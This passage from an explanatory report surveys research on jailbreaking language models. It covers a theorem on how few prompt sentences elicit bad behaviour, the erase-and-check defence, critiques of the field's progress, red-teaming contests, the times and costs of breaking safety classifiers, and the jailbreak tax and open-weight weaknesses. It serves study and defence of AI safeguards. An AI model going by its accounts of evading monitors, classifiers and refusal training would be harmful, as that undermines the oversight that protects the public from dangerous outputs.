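Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small but, by assumption, not zero. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved part is evidence that the text comes from that part. On average, it multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by at least about e^β, where β measures how easily the two parts can be told apart. After n such sentences the odds are roughly αe^(βn), so the ill-behaved part outweighs the well-behaved part once n passes log(1/α)/β.

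The theorem makes this precise. It scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and proves that some prompt brings the model's average score to within any chosen margin ε of a bad level that the ill-behaved part never rises above. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Because the prompt's length depends on the logarithm of α, making a behaviour much rarer gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on LLaMA models that β is between 5 and 20. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would then lengthen the prompt by only about one to three sentences. They also tested Llama 2 13B Chat, using prompts generated by a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. The formula predicted that the original model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it changed at a similar length. This supports the mechanism for a personality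 trait, but doesn't show that it holds for accurate instructions on a dangerous subject.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model contains an ill-behaved part that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so the experiments used a specially trained copy. The theorem also assumes that the developer leaves the model unchanged while it is in use, so it does not cover methods that adjust the model's internal activity as it answers. It also does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely.

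Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. But if a few sentences are enough to bring out unwanted behaviour, the limit would have to be too strict for ordinary use. A length limit would be practical only if the unwanted behaviour were far rarer, or much harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Safety training may work against the second condition. In their experiments, β, which measures how distinguishable the two kinds of behaviour are, was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the original. This led them to conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

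The theorem barely applies to filters outside the model. One extension covers a system that writes several replies and shows the best-behaved one. At the estimated values of β, choosing among 1,000 replies lengthens the guaranteed prompt by less than one and a half sentences. But the proof assumes that the system always shows a reply, so it does not cover a separate program that blocks the prompt or withholds every reply. The theorem is therefore evidence against relying on training alone, but it does not show that a chatbot service with such filters must be breakable.

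### A defence with a guarantee

Erase-and-check, a defence by Kumar and colleagues, is such a separate program. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs a safety filter on the prompt, then deletes the last token and runs the filter again, repeating until it has deleted 20 tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful. When an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The suffix therefore cannot hide a request that the filter would have flagged without it, even if the suffix comes from a new kind of attack.

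Without erase-and-check, 12 tokens added by an adapted version of GCG were enough to reduce the detection rate of one filter, a small trained classifier, to zero. With erase-and-check, the guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's rate on plain harmful requests, which was 100% of 120 test requests for the trained classifier and 92% of 520 for Llama 2. When used to defend against suffixes, the procedure still let through about 98% of harmless prompts with the classifier and 97% with Llama 2.

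The computation required depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The counts below follow from the paper's rules for a 100-token prompt, including any tokens the attacker added.

| Position of added tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | more than 5 × 10^20 |

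For scattered tokens, the procedure must try every way of deleting up to the permitted number. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of three deletions, it must check the full prompt, 100 single deletions, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. In timed tests with the small classifier, one check for a block of up to 30 tokens took about 0.3 seconds on average, but scattered deletions of up to six tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also tested a shortcut for suffixes that checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of GCG prompts but gives no guarantee.

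The guarantee holds only if the attack stays within the chosen number of tokens and leaves the original request intact, so it does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or hides it in a long story. The proof also relies on the filter recognising the plain request as harmful, a judgement that nobody has defined formally. The guarantee therefore applies to attacks like GCG, whose suffixes in the original transfer tests were about 20 tokens long, but not to jailbreaks in general. It is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which allows longer prompts and assumes no separate filter.

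### The argument that the field is making no progress

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr think that research on such attacks has become less productive since it moved from images to language. The group includes some of the researchers most experienced at breaking defences. Their position paper, first posted in February 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that if ten years of work could not solve the precisely defined problem of small pixel changes, researchers have little hope with a problem that is harder to define, solve and evaluate.

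Besides the difficulties of defining harm and searching over text, they stress that results are hard to reproduce. Companies update their models without notice and add filters that outsiders cannot see. A researcher who repeats an attack a month later may be testing a different system. If the attack fails, the researcher cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that particular prompt.

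One of the four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field looks less successful because it has finally taken on the real problem. On this view, small pixel changes were always a simplified exercise, and researchers could have set similar exercises for text, such as attacks of a fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues accept that work on real systems is valuable when it reveals a clear and immediate danger. For scientific understanding, however, they want more of the restricted problems, because these allow proper measurement and comparison. Erase-and-check's 20-token limit, for example, makes a proof possible but also keeps it from covering most real jailbreaks.

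Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassified images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to give the right answer each time. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. Some researchers have tried to find and suppress the internal activity that precedes harmful output. Rando and colleagues compare this approach to the failed detectors for adversarial images, and cite attacks that have already bypassed it.

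Some people think that layers of safeguards can make failure rare enough, even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have clearly protected users. But they object that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated and secret system, and that such secrecy has led to serious security breaches in the past. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a company's claims about its safeguards, but it does not show that the safeguards fail.

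The remaining view is that newer models are already harder to attack, and they cite OpenAI's study of longer reasoning among the evidence for it. They accept that this may be true in general, but say that it mostly concerns typical attacks and that on worst-case security "we have barely improved". Conceding that newer models may be generally harder to attack makes the paper's subtitle too strong. Their argument shows that progress against the strongest attacks is small and hard to measure, but there could still be real progress against ordinary ones.

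### Average and worst-case security

A system can perform well on average and still have a poor worst case. If it blocks 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it blocks 1,000 in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the system would have to block about 99.999% of attempts.

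Real attempts are not independent. An attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next prompt, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The attacker can also reuse and share a prompt that works, so one success may lead to thousands. But 1,000 small variations on a bad idea may all fail for the same reason, and a company may ban the account long before the last attempt. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 63%, and the average block rate alone is not enough to tell which.

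## Red-teaming and tests of deployed systems

Human red teams were attacking chatbots before GCG. The New York Times (2023) reported that, before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers got the system to suggest ways to buy illegal firearms online and to describe how to make dangerous substances from household items. GCG showed that a program could do part of this work.

### GCG's influence in practice

On the website of Gray Swan, a security company that two of them founded, Kolter and his co-authors call GCG the first automated jailbreaking method and credit it with "sparking a gold rush of research". They count more than 400 citations in less than a year. The claim to be first is somewhat overstated, since automated searches such as ARCA came earlier, though they barely worked on aligned chatbots. The citations are good evidence that GCG influenced researchers, but weak evidence that it influenced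 companies.

GCG's clearest documented effect is on later work by the researchers who developed it. In June 2024 Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others presented Circuit Breakers, a defence that adaptive attacks later defeated completely, as a response to "the urgent concerns raised by our attack from last July" (Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*). At least one company, Anthropic, has also used GCG to test its models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Anthropic researchers, includes it among 28 attacks on Claude models. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, not from academic papers, so Anthropic still seems to give more weight to attacks that people devise themselves than to published algorithms.

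Gray Swan is a business that grew out of the research. Fredrikson is its chief executive and Kolter its chief scientist, according to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*. Eleven recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, list the company as a security evaluator, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*).

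The company has also run 19 public contests since September 2024, in which people try to break AI models for prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Fredrikson told Kahn (2026) that contestants in the first one broke models from every developer. They often broke Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson said that the leading developers had since made their models substantially more robust.

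Results from November 2026 are consistent with this, though no comparable figures exist for 2024. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 230 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Low success rates could also partly reflect a shortage of good attackers. The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking today's agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

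Kolter joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in August 2024. OpenAI (2024) cited his work on automated methods for evaluating robustness, a field that includes GCG, but this does not prove that GCG itself led to the appointment. He chairs the committee, which can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025), and he still held the post in September 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). He therefore has senior roles both at Gray Swan, which evaluates OpenAI's models, and on the committee that oversees their safety. This overlap is a reason to want confirmation of Gray Swan's results from testers without such ties, though it does not make the results wrong. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported wider doubts about the independence of outside testing and the state of its science.

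### From refusals to layered safeguards

In 2023 a chatbot's main protection was its training to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker often needed only one prompt that overcame it. Companies have since added safeguards around the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, describes monitors that catch harmful replies before the user sees them, systems that detect and ban malicious users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. An attacker now needs a prompt that makes the model comply and gets the request and the reply past the monitors. Each failed attempt may draw attention to the attacker's account. No document establishes that GCG led companies to add these safeguards, and handmade jailbreaks gave them the same reason to do so.

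Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in January 2025, are a prominent example. They are separate models that check a conversation against written rules (the "constitution") and block it if it violates them. Anthropic ran a bounty programme inviting outsiders to attack the classifiers, and participants in a later public challenge defeated them. Anthropic released a successor in 2026.

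Zhu and colleagues tested the version of the classifier then in use on three Claude models. They applied a range of attacks to 25 forbidden biology requests and counted how many exchanges the classifier failed to block. It blocked almost all exchanges for many of the attacks, but it missed 92% to 100% of those using Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in 2026. The models may still have refused some of these requests themselves, but the classifier no longer added a separate layer of protection against this attack.

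Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs only black-box access, so unlike GCG it does not rely on transfer from open models. GCG itself no longer seems to be much of a threat to these classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found that Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the only attack that frequently succeeded against the classifier on all three models while barely reducing the quality of their answers. GCG also barely reduces quality, so its success against the classifier must have been less frequent on at least one of them.

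### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Systems have not improved since 2023 if the only measure is whether an expert can break them.

The institute therefore also measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, compared these times across systems and kinds of request.

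| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One system, different kinds of request | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological requests) |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the roughly 40-fold increase reflects a different kind of attack as well as a longer one. A publicly known jailbreak was enough for the older system, but the experts had to develop a new one for the later system. The institute links the progress to extra safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers and new safety training at OpenAI. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so 40-fold is not a general rate of improvement.

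The contrast between biological and other requests explains why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users post successful jailbreaks. Developers have built some monitors specifically for biological weapons, and these don't detect fraud or hacking. The institute adds that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer harmless questions. Protection varied even within a subject, and some systems answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

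In data from a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Many people had expected smarter models to become robust by themselves, but more capable models did only slightly better, and Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in defences. These results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that o1 resisted many attacks better when it reasoned for longer, because OpenAI varied the reasoning of a single model, whereas the contest compared models with different training and safeguards.

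Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", since it depends heavily on who is attacking. A novice would need far longer than the institute's experts, while a team that has broken one system may break a similar one faster. Defenders can also fix the weaknesses testers report, after which the old figure no longer applies. Davies expects attackers to keep finding more sophisticated methods and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against determined adversaries.

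Testers' access also matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed nine outside testers for one developer, including Gray Swan and the UK institute, and found that none had more than three weeks of continuous access before a release. Criminals and hostile governments have no such deadline once a model is public. But companies can give testers help that ordinary attackers lack. For example, Gray Swan's private contests sometimes use models with their guardrails removed.

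### The price of a jailbreak

To measure robustness, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend, in dollars, to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI published the results in July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and a technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

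FAR.AI's test covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject cost about $58, and breaking it on cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI set the limit in money rather than hours, so it cannot be converted into the UK institute's measure.

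"Held" is therefore a modest claim, as FAR.AI stresses. Even $14,000 is little for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The estimates are for an attacker who does little more than run the toolkit, and on some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. They also leave out the cost of developing such a toolkit, so they understate what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

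Fable 5, one of the two models that held up in FAR.AI's tests, had failed elsewhere only weeks before the results came out. In June the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak on cybersecurity, one of the subjects FAR.AI tested, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem (AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

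The two results do not conflict with the UK institute's having broken every system it tested, either. FAR.AI automated known kinds of attack, while the institute's experts invent new ones when those fail. The institute's December 2025 report also covered earlier models.

FAR.AI concludes from the hundredfold spread in price that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that every weakness it found already has a defence in use at another company. This is convincing for ordinary attacks, and it puts the responsibility on the developers whose models broke cheaply. But a test made up of known attacks will mostly find weaknesses with known defences. FAR.AI wrote in an earlier article, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that there were "still no technical solutions to many of the problems we find".

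A newer measure, the Safety Index, does not account for cost. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced it on 1 December. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, so a model cannot get the top score by refusing everything. Four of its five tests already existed, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used. Later versions will include more sophisticated attacks.

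The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it means that a closed model's higher score may come from the developer's service rather than from better training.

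### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

An attack can succeed and still produce poor answers. Many jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that the model has to decode it before answering. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the jailbreak tax, and a developer might hope that it makes a jailbroken model less dangerous.

Zhu and colleagues tested this hope on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions in place of harmful ones. For each attack they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Much of the difference came from disguised requests that Haiku, unlike the stronger models, could not read. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's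 score by just 2%.

The tax remained in some cases. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on memory. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, a subset of the attacks cut performance on an agentic task by 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for months of work on a weapon, which would also require equipment and practical skill. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. Their evidence supports this, particularly since the attack that best evaded the classifiers was also one of those that reduced the model's abilities least.

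### Models that anyone can download

Most of the progress since 2023 has been on models that run on their developers' own computers. Users of downloadable, or open-weight, models can switch off the monitors and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer cannot patch copies that people already have. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

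In *Security Stress Test*, a study for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but their three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, which worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add filters, so part of this failure was avoidable.

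Open-weight models also vary widely in how often they comply with harmful requests without any jailbreak. In December 2026, Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes and unconnected to Gray Swan's contests, tested 15 of them as agents in an offline environment. It gave each model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

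The repeated runs were far from independent. If each of M3.1 Flash's runs had carried an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, five tries would have succeeded on about 95% of requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, presumably because the model consistently refused some requests and consistently accepted others. Simple repetition still helped the attacker considerably, and Arena did not test how much a person could achieve by rewording a request after each refusal.

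Weak safeguards on open-weight models also limit what strong safeguards on closed ones can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute says that protecting the most capable systems gives governments and companies time, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This delay lasts only until a comparable open model appears. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models overall. On cyberattacks, the UK institute puts the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

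Developers could instead remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, so that a jailbreak would give access to less of it. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but is unsure how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.
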